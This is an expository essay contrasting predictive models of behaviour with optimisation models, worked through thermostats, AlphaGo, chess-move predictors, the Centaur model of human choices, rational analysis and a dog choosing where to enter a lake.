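# Predictive models of behaviour and optimisation algorithms: when a model describes a system and when it is the system

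## Two ways to write down what a system does

A predictive model of behaviour maps a system's past inputs and actions directly to its next action. An optimisation model combines a goal with a description of the system's surroundings and derives the action that would best serve the goal. Biologists write both kinds of model for foraging animals, economists for shoppers, and engineers for heating controllers and game-playing programs. Two such models can match on every action a system ever takes and still differ in length, running time, and what they lead a reader to expect inside the system.

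A *system* is anything an observer can separate from the rest of the world and treat as having inputs and outputs. At each step it receives an input, such as a temperature reading, and returns an action, such as switching a heater on. The inputs and actions so far make up its *history*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. The *environment* is whatever turns the system's actions into its next inputs, and to *specify* the environment is to write down the rule by which it does this. An *objective* is the quantity that an optimisation maximises or minimises. Economists call it utility, machine learning researchers call it reward, and behavioural biologists call it currency.

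Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, put both kinds of writing into this vocabulary. What they call a device is a function that takes a history and returns probabilities for the next action, with nothing in between. What they call an agent takes more ingredients: an environment $\mu$, a utility function $u$ that gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$, smaller than 1, which makes later utility count for less. For an agent that always acts for the best, the value of taking action $y$ after history $h$ is

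$$V(h,y)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\left[\,u(hyx)+\gamma\max_{y'}V(hyx,y')\,\right]$$

The value $V$ of an action is the average, over the inputs $x$ that the environment might return, of the utility of the lengthened history $hyx$ plus the discounted value of the best next action. The best policy chooses an action with the highest $V$, breaking ties at random.

Both routes end in a policy, and any policy is the solution to some optimisation problem. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) shows this with an objective that scores 1 for whatever the system does and 0 for anything else. Even a brick maximises such an objective perfectly. Orseau and colleagues likewise hold that every physical system can be described in both ways. Showing that a system can be described as pursuing a goal therefore doesn't distinguish it from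 any other system. It is more useful to ask whether including the goal makes the description shorter or the predictions better.

### A stone, a thermostat and a Go network

Orseau and colleagues apply the two descriptions to a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer, examples they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's essay *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007).

Saying that a thrown stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola rather than some other path to the ground. Newtonian physics describes the path directly: the stone's horizontal speed stays constant and its downward speed grows at a fixed rate. We could change the goal to "follow a parabola", but that goal already contains the physics, so the direct description is shorter.

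The thermostat is a tie. As a device, it follows the rule "if temperature is below the command, start heating"; as an agent, it has the goal "make sure the temperature is close to the command". A small calculation shows how the goal yields the rule. Suppose that the setting is 20 degrees, that the next reading rises by one degree with the heater on, and that it falls by one degree with the heater off. The objective is the gap between the next reading and 20, the smaller the better. At 18 degrees, heating leads to 19 and a gap of 1, while not heating leads to 17 and a gap of 3, so the optimisation gives "heat". At 22 it gives "do not heat". (At exactly 20 both actions leave a gap of 1 and the objective does not decide between them, whereas the direct rule gives "do not heat".)

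All that work has reproduced a one-line rule. A goal shortens a description when one brief statement determines the responses to many situations that a direct map would have to list, and the thermostat has hardly anything to list. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) gives a related condition for talk of goals in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, but "it wants food" does. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because one mechanism explains everything it does.

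Orseau and colleagues use the policy network of AlphaGo as their Go player. AlphaGo, built by DeepMind, was the first program to beat a professional at the full-sized game. The network takes in a board position and returns a probability for each legal move. The complete program also searches through possible continuations, but the network can play without that search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that the stronger policy network, without search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that runs 100,000 simulations for every move. A direct description of this network is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights. The description in terms of a goal, "it wants to win at the game of go", is far shorter, although the network may only react to the current board.

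That margin leaves out two things. First, the sentence about winning is short because the rules of Go, which specify the board's part of the environment, are also short and the reader already has them. Second, a short description can take a lot of computation to use. Silver and colleagues put Go at about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, so deriving the best move from the goal alone would mean considering roughly $250^{150}$ sequences of play, whereas the network returns its move in about 3 milliseconds. In practice, we can predict from "it wants to win" that the network will play well and probably beat a weaker opponent, but seldom where it will place the next stone.

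If computing time didn't matter, the shortest direct map would be at most slightly longer than the goal description. A direct map may be any program, including one that combines the objective with a general-purpose planner, and that program is longer than the goal description only by the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues make this point in terms of algorithmic information theory and observe that it is much weaker when the measure also counts running time. They also let the measure depend on what the observer knows and can compute, so one description is shorter than another only relative to a particular observer.

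### Dennett's stances

Orseau and colleagues offer devices and agents as formal versions of two of Dennett's strategies for predicting things. Dennett introduced both in *Intentional Systems* (1971), using the example of a chess computer. A predictor who takes the *physical stance* starts from the machine's physical state and applies the laws of nature, following the input energies through the circuits until a move comes out. This would work in principle, but nobody could do it. A predictor who takes the *intentional stance* asks which move would be most rational, given the goals and rules of chess and the information the machine has. This prediction fails if the machine's design has a flaw or if the predictor is too weak a player to find the best move. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) turns the intentional stance into a general procedure. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent,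 works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will further those desires in light of those beliefs. The *design stance* lies between the physical and intentional stances. A predictor who takes it expects an alarm clock to ring at the hour set on its dial, whatever the clock is made of.

The stances correspond only loosely to the two kinds of model. A predictive model of behaviour does not need to include any physics, because an observer could fit one to a record of inputs and actions without looking inside the system. The rule "If the temperature is below the command, start heating" seems closer to the design stance, which Orseau and colleagues leave out.

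Dennett also changed his emphasis on how much depends on the observer. In 1971 he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. Ten years later he wanted to discourage the view that belief is in the eye of the beholder. He argued that an observer is free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it then works is an objective fact. It works badly for a lectern, for example. One can explain why a lectern stays put by crediting it with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there, but everyone already knew it would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit. Dennett also imagines Martians who predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from the motion of particles. He thinks they would still miss something real if they failed to see that countless other movements would have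 placed the same order for 500 shares, with the same effect on the market. If he is right, an optimisation model can capture a pattern that a perfect step-by-step prediction leaves out, so its brevity does more than save calculation. Orseau and colleagues stay closer to his earlier wording and give the answer as a subjective probability, relative to an observer.

### What the scientist wrote, what the system runs, what made it

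People often confuse the model a scientist wrote to describe a system, the process the system runs, and the process that made the system, though these can differ even for something as simple as a thermostat.

An old thermostat has a metal strip that bends as the room cools and closes a contact. A heating engineer may well write that the thermostat keeps the room as near to 20 degrees as it can. That is an optimisation model, but nothing in the thermostat lists the available actions or scores them. The engineer's sentence is therefore an *as-if description*, which fits the behaviour without implying that the thermostat carries out the optimisation. Even the link to temperature depends more on how the mechanism is installed than on the mechanism itself. Dennett points out that the same control mechanism with other attachments could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

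A controller could replace the strip. It would forecast the next reading with the heater on and with the heater off, then pick the action whose forecast is closer to the setting. It could switch at exactly the same moments as the strip, and the engineer's sentence would fit it equally well. But this controller is an *optimiser*, a system that itself searches among options and picks by an objective. Hubinger and colleagues stress that whether something is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not on its inputs and outputs.

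How the thermostat came to exist is a separate matter. Somebody in a workshop tried strips and contacts until one arrangement held a room steady, which was a search with an objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle and optimises nothing, although its designer searched through possible caps for one that would work. Both are *selected systems*, meaning that an outside optimisation process shaped them, whether or not they optimise anything themselves. Living things are selected systems too, with evolution as the outside process. On this account, most organisms, such as plants, only carry out responses that evolution selected in advance, whereas people also plan, and for ends that may do nothing to spread their genes.

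AlphaGo's networks show the difference between how a system is made and how it runs. Silver and colleagues first trained a 13-layer network on 30 million positions to predict human experts' moves, and it predicted 57.0% of them correctly on positions it had not met in training. They then copied the network and trained the copy by playing it against its own earlier versions, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Both networks have the same layers and turn a board into probabilities in the same way, but the first was optimised to match human moves and the copy was further optimised to win. Whether those layers carry out anything like a search depends on the weights, and can't be determined from the training record or the win rate.

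### Marr's levels

In *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) distinguishes three levels of description that help with the question of what a system runs. His example is a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the register computes and why. It adds, because the rules that people find fair for a bill define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. The middle level is the procedure and the notation it works on, such as adding Arabic numerals from the right with carrying. The bottom level is the physical material, which in the register is wires and transistors. A child who adds on paper may follow the same procedure in a different material. Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely, so knowing one leaves a wide choice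 at the next.

An optimisation model usually sits at Marr's top level, where its objective explains why the system does what it does. A direct map can sit there too. A table that gives the sum for each pair of numbers also states what a cash register computes, and it leaves the procedure just as open. The thermostat's one-line rule and its goal of keeping close to the commanded temperature are both descriptions at this level. Neither shows whether the thermostat compares forecasts or merely has a part that bends with temperature, so finding that out requires looking one level down.

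Marr's levels do not cover how a system came to be. Poggio, who worked out the original scheme with Marr, adds learning and evolution above the other levels in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012). He argues that someone who knows how a system learns can sometimes reproduce its abilities without knowing what it computes. One of the objections he includes from colleagues is that learning has its own theory, procedure and mechanism, so it would be something to analyse at three levels rather than a level itself. That objection seems right, and it is a reason to treat how a system was made as a separate question. The neuroscientist Pillow (2024), who once admired the scheme, now finds it inapplicable to many forms of inquiry and too prescriptive about the correct one. The scheme can still be used to check what a description leaves open, because that use does not require it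 to prescribe the correct form of inquiry.

### The order of work

Someone describing an unfamiliar system does best to start by writing both a predictive model and an optimisation model, so that there are two to compare. They can then test both on the same record of behaviour, counting each model's errors and length. Looking inside the system is worthwhile only after that, because the observer can use the models to decide what to look for. A planner, for example, leaves different traces from a table of responses. If the optimisation model fits well, the next question is whether its objective and its picture of the environment exist in the system or only in the observer's description. The environment also needs separate attention, because the rules of Go fit on a page but nobody can write down the surroundings of a person, or of a machine that is supposed to cope with anything. The last question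 is whether a model is still only a description once it runs. A simulated calculator really adds, but it takes an argument to show which other systems are like it.

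## Writing a model that predicts the behaviour

To write a predictive model of a system's behaviour, the modeller needs a record of what the system received and what it did, and first has to choose which inputs and outputs to include. Suppose somebody logs a thermostat's temperature reading and the state of its heater every minute for a winter, but not the dial setting. If the dial stayed at 20 degrees all winter, the rule "heat below 20 degrees" fits every entry. If somebody later turns the dial down to 17, the rule wrongly predicts heating at 18 degrees. More data from the same winter would not have exposed the mistake, because the dial never moved.

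After fixing the inputs and outputs, the modeller decides how much of the history the model may use and picks a class of models. The modeller then fits one model from that class to part of the record, scores it on the rest, and tests it under changed conditions.

### How much history, and what kind of model

A longer history can carry more information, but it leaves fewer observations of each possible history. If a rat presses one of two levers and either gets a reward or doesn't, each trial can go four ways, so the last five trials can form $4^5 = 1{,}024$ different histories. A table with a separate entry for each would be mostly empty after a few hundred trials. Modellers therefore use only the last few steps, or use a model that compresses the past into a few numbers and updates them after every trial.

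Predicting someone's actions can require more history than finding the best action does. In chess, the best move depends only on the current position, together with castling rights and a few similar facts. But people form plans, and their earlier moves reveal those plans. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, left earlier positions out of their model of human players' moves because they judged the effect on human play to be small. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, restored them in Maia-3, the newest model in the same line. Prediction improved substantially when the model received the seven previous positions as well as the current one, and extending this to 31 brought no significant further gain.

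The class of models is the set of rules that the modeller chooses from when fitting. These could be tables of frequencies, equations with a few adjustable numbers, neural networks or short computer programs. A larger class can match more kinds of behaviour, but the modeller needs more data to choose a rule from it.

### Scoring with log-likelihood

One could score a model by counting its correct predictions. That throws information away, since a model that gave the actual choice a probability of 51% gets the same credit as one that gave it 99%. Most of the work described here uses the *log-likelihood* instead, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action the system actually took. Researchers usually average it over all $N$ actions and reverse the sign, so that lower is better:

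$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(a_t\mid h_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $h_t$ is the history before it. A model that always gives probability 1 to the action that happens scores 0. Guessing evenly between two actions scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. A model that gives zero probability to an action that then happens scores infinity.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that over 100 trials the rat repeated its last lever press 40 times out of 50 after a reward and 20 times out of 50 after no reward. Model A ignores rewards and predicts a repeat with probability 0.6. Model B uses the last reward and predicts a repeat with probability 0.8 after a reward and 0.4 after none. Each model's probabilities are the observed frequencies, which maximise the likelihood of the training data under that model.

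We then watch 20 new trials. The rat repeats 9 times out of 10 after a reward and 3 times out of 10 after none. The scores are

$$\text{A: } -\tfrac{1}{20}(12\ln 0.6+8\ln 0.4)\approx 0.673$$

$$\text{B: } -\tfrac{1}{20}(9\ln 0.8+\ln 0.2+3\ln 0.4+7\ln 0.6)\approx 0.497$$

Scores are easier to read as probabilities. The geometric mean of the probabilities Model A assigned to the rat's actual choices was $e^{-0.673}\approx 0.51$, hardly better than a coin flip, and Model B's was about 0.61. Model B contains no goal and no account of how the levers deliver rewards.

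Testing a model on new trials matters because a flexible enough model can memorise the trials it was fitted to. New rats are a stronger test than new trials from the same rat, and a box with different levers is stronger still.

### Networks with one to four units

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted recurrent networks to data much like the rat's. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers from one trial to the next and updates them with each new input. Their networks often carried only one to four numbers. Each network took in the subject's last action, the state it led to and the reward, and gave a probability for each possible next action. The data came from eight datasets covering six tasks. In one task, reversal learning, one action pays off more often than the other until the odds switch without warning.

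For comparison, Ji-An and colleagues implemented more than 30 existing models of the animal tasks. Some of these keep a running value for each action and adjust it after rewards, and others infer which action currently gives the most reward. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with 2 to 10 for these models, so it could more easily memorise the data. To guard against this, they split each animal's record into ten blocks, kept one for testing, used the other nine for training and choosing settings, and repeated this for each block.

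The networks predicted the animals' choices better than every existing model. Networks with two units did best for two monkeys in reversal learning, and networks with four units did best for 17 mice in a harder task. The networks have no built-in assumption that the animals make the most of their information, and they also outperformed an ideal observer, a model that is given the full structure of the task and draws the best possible inferences from the rewards. From this result, Ji-An and colleagues conclude that the animals' behaviour in these tasks is suboptimal.

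Adding units stopped helping once the model had between one and four, which is an estimate of how many separate summaries of the past these animals' choices depend on. One can also inspect a model this small. With one unit and two actions, its whole state reduces to a single preference, $L=\ln\big(p(A_1)/p(A_2)\big)$, and one can plot how much $L$ changes after each combination of action and reward. The plots showed patterns that the older models had missed, such as learning rates that vary and a tendency to repeat choices that depends on the current preference.

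The networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject before they outperformed the simpler models, but the people in the human datasets had done only 150 to 200 each. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large network on all subjects together, then trained a small one to reproduce its probabilities for a single subject. For one representative mouse, this reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. With the same method, networks of 5 to 20 units fit the human choices best.

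Reading a plot of a network's state still takes some training. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, searched for computer programs that a person can read. They adapted FunSearch, a tool in which a language model writes programs and an evolutionary algorithm uses the higher-scoring ones as starting points for new variants. On data from three species doing a reward-learning task, the resulting programs predicted choices better than the best existing models for each species. A later preprint, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, selects programs for simplicity as well as fit. It also reports that some of the programs' new predictions held up when the researchers re-analysed existing data, which is stronger evidence than the fit used to select the programs.

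### Predicting human chess moves

Chess allows a direct comparison with optimisation, because existing programs that search for the best move can also be used to predict what a person will play. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) tested 15 versions of the engine Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth. The stronger versions predicted players' moves better at almost every skill level, whereas shallow versions should have predicted weaker players best if those players simply searched less deeply. Leela, an engine built on a neural network, matched more human moves, but each version matched about as many at every skill level, so none was specific to a particular kind of player.

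They then built Maia, which uses the same kind of network as Leela but is trained on human games from the website Lichess and does not search through possible continuations. They trained nine versions, each on games between players within a narrow range of ratings, and each predicted moves best for players near its own range.

Tang and colleagues later tested engines and Maia models on the same positions. The table gives the percentage of human moves each predicted correctly, with players grouped from weaker to stronger.

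| Predictor | Skilled | Advanced | Master | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, deepest setting tested | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 | 40.4 |
| Leela, best of three versions | 40.5 | 44.5 | 48.7 | 44.5 |
| Maia trained on players rated about 1100 | 51.5 | 49.1 | 45.9 | 48.8 |
| Maia trained on players rated about 1900 | 48.5 | 52.3 | 53.2 | 51.3 |
| Maia-2 | 51.7 | 54.2 | 53.9 | 53.3 |

Stockfish would beat any of these players, but its accuracy at predicting their moves is about 13 percentage points lower than Maia-2's. In the third row, the Maia trained on the weakest players is 11 points ahead of Leela on the "skilled" group but falls behind it on the masters. Strong players' moves are closer to the best ones, so a predictive model can do worse outside the population it was trained on than a program trained without human games.

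Maia-3 predicts the human move in 57.1% of 884,049 positions from fast games played in 2022, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. Monroe and colleagues compared Maia-3 only with other predictors of human moves, not with Stockfish. Maia-2 has been compared with both, and judging by those results, Maia-3 probably leads Stockfish by around 18 percentage points, although the two comparisons used games played at different speeds. Search adds little to accuracy in this task. Allie, an earlier predictor, scored 55.7% without it and 55.9% with it. The same network design, trained on an engine's own games, plays strong chess without search. No model could reach 100%, because two players with the same rating will often play different moves in the same position.

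### One model for 160 experiments

The models so far each cover one game or a few similar tasks. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) attempted something much broader in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as plain text, with each document containing the instructions and everything one participant saw and chose in a session. The collection, called Psych-101, holds about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. To build their model, Centaur, they took Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, kept its parameters fixed and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained the new parameters to predict the participants' choices and ignored errors on all the other text.

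On participants who were not in its training data, Centaur had an average negative log-likelihood of 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for a set of specialised models from the research literature. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 0.64, 0.56 and 0.57 for the choice the participant actually made. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Part of this advantage may come from the set-up, since each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur was given each person's earlier choices and could adjust its predictions to, for example, someone who rarely changes keys.

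Binz and colleagues then took a Psych-101 task about spaceships looking for treasure and tested Centaur on a version retold with magic carpets. Centaur scored 0.51 and the specialised model 0.61. They also added a third option to a task that Centaur had seen with two. Centaur scored 0.42, while the specialised model scored 0.98, close to the 1.10 expected from guessing evenly among three options. On logical reasoning, which they had kept out of the training data, Centaur scored 1.65, better than Llama's 1.92. That still corresponds to a typical probability of only about 0.19 for the answer a person gave.

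### What Centaur's critics found

High scores on new participants do not show which parts of the text Centaur relies on. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu separated the task description from the choice history and found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from regularities in the sequence of choices. Centaur outperformed specialised models even without the task description, and underperformed in other tasks without the choice history.

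Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur does best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when only the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two when only the choices were left. It did worse in every altered condition than with the original text, so the text makes some difference. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and exploits statistical cues, though they add that this does not invalidate the general approach.

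The test with only the choices is the most damaging, because it shows that a model can win this comparison without any information about the task itself. The misleading instruction is weaker evidence, because the text after it still recorded what real participants had pressed, and they had not pressed J every time. A good predictor of those people should disregard an instruction they were visibly not following. Liu and Ding also describe the problem as overfitting, but Centaur has not merely memorised its training participants, since it predicts new ones too. It has learned habits that people in the same experiment share, and testing it on new people in that experiment cannot reveal this.

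Predicting a person's next choice also differs from producing a whole session of human-like choices. In ordinary scoring, the person's real choice replaces the model's guess after every trial, so mistakes never build up. Suppose a participant switches levers on one trial in ten, always shortly after the odds change. A model that predicts "same as last time" with probability 0.9 gets a good score of 0.325 without using the rewards at all. If it had to generate its own choices, it would switch at random moments.

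Binz and colleagues ran Centaur on its own output in three tasks. In one, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored its options to a similar degree. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), however, found that Centaur predicts well but generates behaviour that diverges systematically from human data. One of the tests was reversal learning, which belongs to a class of task Centaur had trained on, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to fully explain the divergence.

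### Does prediction explain anything?

A second line of criticism would stand even if Centaur passed all these tests. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes the inference from replicated behaviour to a shared mechanism, and calls for careful examination of the training data before interpreting the performance. The objection is sound as far as it goes. Model B above predicts the rat's behaviour fairly well, but it doesn't explain why a reward makes a repeat more likely, and many mechanisms would produce the same two frequencies.

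Binz and colleagues published before Liu and Ding's tests, so they could not respond to them. They call a predictive model a first step towards explanation and leave translating it into a theory as the next. As evidence that Centaur captures more than behaviour, they report that its internal activity predicts brain scans of people doing the magic-carpet task better than Llama's does. This shows that Centaur and the brain share some information, but not that they use the same procedure.

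Binz and colleagues' better argument is a worked example. People saw two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts of differing reliability, and chose one. The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of the choices. The explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. A formal model of this rule scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, which combines misfit with a penalty for extra parameters, and Centaur scored 72.5. Lower scores are better, so the choices contained a pattern that the rule did not capture.

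They therefore looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In every case, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert had approved it. The tie-break rule cannot produce such a choice, because the ratings are not tied. Replacing it with a weighted average of counting ratings and trusting the better experts lowered the score to 71.7, as good as Centaur's. The explanation comes from the readable rule, while the comparison with Centaur showed that some of the earlier rule's errors were not just noise. Like an as-if description, the averaged rule could still fit the choices without anyone carrying it out in their head.

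### What the model needs, and how it fails

None of these models requires the modeller to state an objective or describe an environment. Maia, for example, could be trained without specifying that players want to win. Modellers may still add such knowledge, as Tang and colleagues did by training Maia-2 to identify legal moves as well as to predict human ones. A predictive model does need a large record of behaviour, and that record reflects the environment in which the behaviour occurred. Each history in it came from a particular dial setting, group of players or schedule of rewards, and the fitted probabilities hold for histories like those.

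This is why a flawed model can score well for a long time, then give wrong predictions, often with high confidence, once something changes that had been constant in the record. Binz and colleagues saw a mild form of this in Minitaur, a smaller version of Centaur that does well close to its training data but generalises less reliably beyond it. Before fitting a model, a modeller should therefore set aside at least one whole condition, such as every day on which the dial stood at 17, and not just a random tenth of the trials. It also helps to rescore the model after deleting an input that ought to matter. If the score barely changes, the model's predictions are based on something else.

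## Writing an optimisation that produces the behaviour

Unlike a predictive model, an optimisation model can be built without a record of the behaviour. Someone who knows how fast a dog runs and swims can calculate where it should jump into a lake to reach a ball soonest, without having seen it fetch. They can then test the model against a record of where the dog actually jumps.

### From a goal to a prediction

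In *Foraging Theory* (1986), a standard book on how animals search for food, David Stephens and John Krebs build optimality models from assumptions about which options the animal has, which quantity it maximises or minimises, and what limits it. A model of a bird feeding its young might assume that the bird chooses how long to search each bush, that it maximises the food it brings home per hour, and that it is limited by its flying speed and by how quickly each bush runs out of caterpillars.

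The psychologist John R. Anderson applied the same approach to human thought in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990) and called it *rational analysis*. Anderson, in *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*, gives it six steps:

1. State exactly what the system's goals are.
2. Write a formal model of the environment to which the system has adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about the costs of computation.
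4. Derive the behaviour that is optimal under the first three steps.
5. Compare it with what experiments have found.
6. If the predictions are off, revise and go round again.

The fourth step is mathematics and leaves nothing to choose, so the theory consists entirely of the first three.

Anderson's main example is memory. He compares a person trying to remember something with a library system answering a query. Looking at a memory that turns out to be irrelevant has a small cost $C_P$, and missing one that the person needed has a larger cost $C_R$. If $P(A)$ is the probability that the person needs memory $A$, the best procedure is to go through memories from the most to the least probable and stop at the first one for which

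$$P(A)\,C_R<\big(1-P(A)\big)\,C_P$$

For instance, if missing the right memory is 19 times as bad as checking a wrong one, the search should stop when the next memory has less than a 1 in 20 chance of being the right one.

The probabilities have to come from the environment. Ideally, someone would follow people around and record each time they needed a particular fact, but Anderson thought this nearly impossible and borrowed a model of library loans. In that model, books differ in popularity, become less popular as they age, and are borrowed at random at a rate that depends on their current popularity. If people's need for facts follows the same pattern, a memory is more likely to be useful the more often they have used it, and less likely as time passes. Anderson derived two well-known experimental results from this assumption, the shape of the forgetting curve and how responses get faster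 with practice.

Anderson also used rational analysis against his own earlier theory, ACT*. People who have learned many facts about a lawyer take longer to recognise any one of them, such as "the lawyer is in the park". ACT* explained this by a fixed amount of activation that divides among the facts. Rational analysis explains it by probability, since each of $n$ facts about the lawyer has a $1/n$ chance of being the relevant one. The two explanations usually predict the same result, but in a 1976 experiment Anderson had varied how often he tested each fact separately from the number of facts, and recognition time followed the probability. He allows that spreading activation may be how the mind keeps track of these probabilities. *Is human cognition adaptive?* (Anderson, 1991) adds mental effort to the objective, so that people maximise the expected gain from thinking minus the effort it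 takes.

### Where the dog should enter the water

A well-known small example of an optimality model involves a Welsh corgi called Elvis. *Do Dogs Know Calculus?* (Pennings, 2003) describes how Pennings stood with Elvis at the edge of Lake Michigan and threw a tennis ball into the water. Elvis could swim straight to the ball, run along the beach to the point nearest the ball and swim from there, or run part of the way and swim diagonally. Pennings assumed that Elvis was trying to minimise the time it took to reach the ball, because the dog's excitement and the look in his eyes seemed to rule out saving energy.

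Suppose that the ball lies $x$ metres off a straight shore, that the point nearest to it is $z$ metres along the beach, and that Elvis enters the water $y$ metres before that point. He runs at speed $r$ and swims at speed $s$, so the total time is

$$T(y)=\frac{z-y}{r}+\frac{\sqrt{x^2+y^2}}{s}$$

To find the minimum, we set the derivative to zero:

$$T'(y)=-\frac{1}{r}+\frac{y}{s\sqrt{x^2+y^2}}=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{y}{\sqrt{x^2+y^2}}=\frac{s}{r}\quad\Rightarrow\quad y=\frac{x}{\sqrt{(r/s)^2-1}}$$

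The distance $z$ has dropped out, so the best entry point doesn't depend on how far along the beach Elvis starts, as long as he starts further away than $y$. If he swam as fast as he ran, there would be no solution and he should swim the whole way.

Pennings timed Elvis over five runs of 20 metres and five swims of 10 metres and averaged the three fastest of each, which gave $r=6.40$ and $s=0.910$ metres per second. Elvis therefore ran about 7.03 times as fast as he swam, and the formula gives $y\approx0.144x$. For a ball 12 metres out, he should enter the water about 1.7 metres before the point on the shore nearest the ball.

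To test this, Pennings chased Elvis down the beach, stuck a screwdriver in the sand where the dog entered the water, and then raced him to the ball with a tape measure. He took 35 measurements in three hours. He didn't measure throws that landed too far from the line he had marked out, and he left out "the couple of times" when Elvis jumped straight in and swam the whole distance. The second omission matters more, since Elvis was furthest from the optimum on those fetches.

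Pennings judged the fit by eye, thought it looked good, and left the statistics to others. In his table, $y/x$ averages about 0.167, and Elvis entered the water earlier than the formula recommends on 23 of the 35 fetches. Without the four points that Pennings says some readers might discount, the average is still 0.158. Elvis has a slight bias towards entering early, but it barely slowed him. With the ball 12 metres out, entering 2.0 metres before the nearest point instead of 1.7 adds about three thousandths of a second. Running all the way to the nearest point adds only 0.13 seconds, whereas swimming the whole way from 15 metres down the beach adds nearly six.

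The measurements are thus good evidence that Elvis usually avoids the slow route, but much weaker evidence about whether he minimises time. It also seems unlikely that a dog could have learned the right entry point by comparing retrieval times that differ by a tenth of a second. Some other rule that happens to give the same point seems more plausible.

### The same point from a simpler rule

Perruchet and Gallego (2006) proposed an optimisation that produces the behaviour. According to Science News' *Calculating Dogs*, they worked with a Labrador called Salsa at a lake near Nîmes and suggested that at each moment a dog takes whichever path brings it towards the ball fastest.

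When the dog still has $u$ metres to run to the nearest point, the ball is $\sqrt{x^2+u^2}$ metres away, and running along the beach closes that distance at

$$r\,\frac{u}{\sqrt{x^2+u^2}}$$

Swimming straight at the ball closes the distance at $s$. The dog should start swimming when running closes it at the same rate, which happens when $u/\sqrt{x^2+u^2}=s/r$. Pennings got the same equation from the derivative, so the entry point is the same. If the ball is 12 metres out and Elvis has 15 metres of beach to run to the point nearest it, running initially closes the distance at 5.0 metres per second. This rate falls to 2.5 when 5 metres of beach are left, and to 0.91, his swimming speed, at 1.7 metres.

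The agreement arises because one more step along the beach adds a little running time and saves a little swimming time, and the two are equal exactly when running brings the dog closer to the ball at its swimming speed. A dog that follows the rule needs a good sense of how fast it is approaching the ball and a rough idea of its swimming speed, but it doesn't need to know the whole route in advance. Perruchet and Gallego consider the rule a more plausible account of what dogs do.

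Pennings wrote that Elvis does no calculations, compared him to a soap bubble that minimises its surface area, and suggested natural selection as a possible cause. As an as-if description, the minimum-time model is compatible with the closing-speed rule, which might be how the dog achieves the minimum. But the rule has its own objective, which is to maximise closing speed at the current moment. On the beach, both objectives always lead to the same action, so no number of throws from the water's edge could show which one Elvis is pursuing, if either.

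### When the dog starts in the water

Pennings found a situation in which the two models predict different routes. He stood in the lake with Elvis beside him, ten or twelve feet from shore, and threw a stick parallel to the beach. Elvis swam to shore, ran along the sand and swam out again. A dog that always maximised its closing speed would never do this, because swimming towards the shore brings it hardly any nearer to the stick. Pennings concluded that Elvis had apparently made a "global" decision at the outset.

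The minimum-time model predicts more than the detour. Suppose that dog and ball are both $x$ metres from shore and $z$ metres apart. Swimming directly takes $z/s$. On the best route by way of the beach, both swimming legs make the same angle with the shore, and the total is $z/r+2x\sqrt{1/s^2-1/r^2}$. The two times are equal when

$$z=2x\sqrt{\frac{r+s}{r-s}}$$

so Elvis should swim directly to anything nearer than that and use the beach for anything further away.

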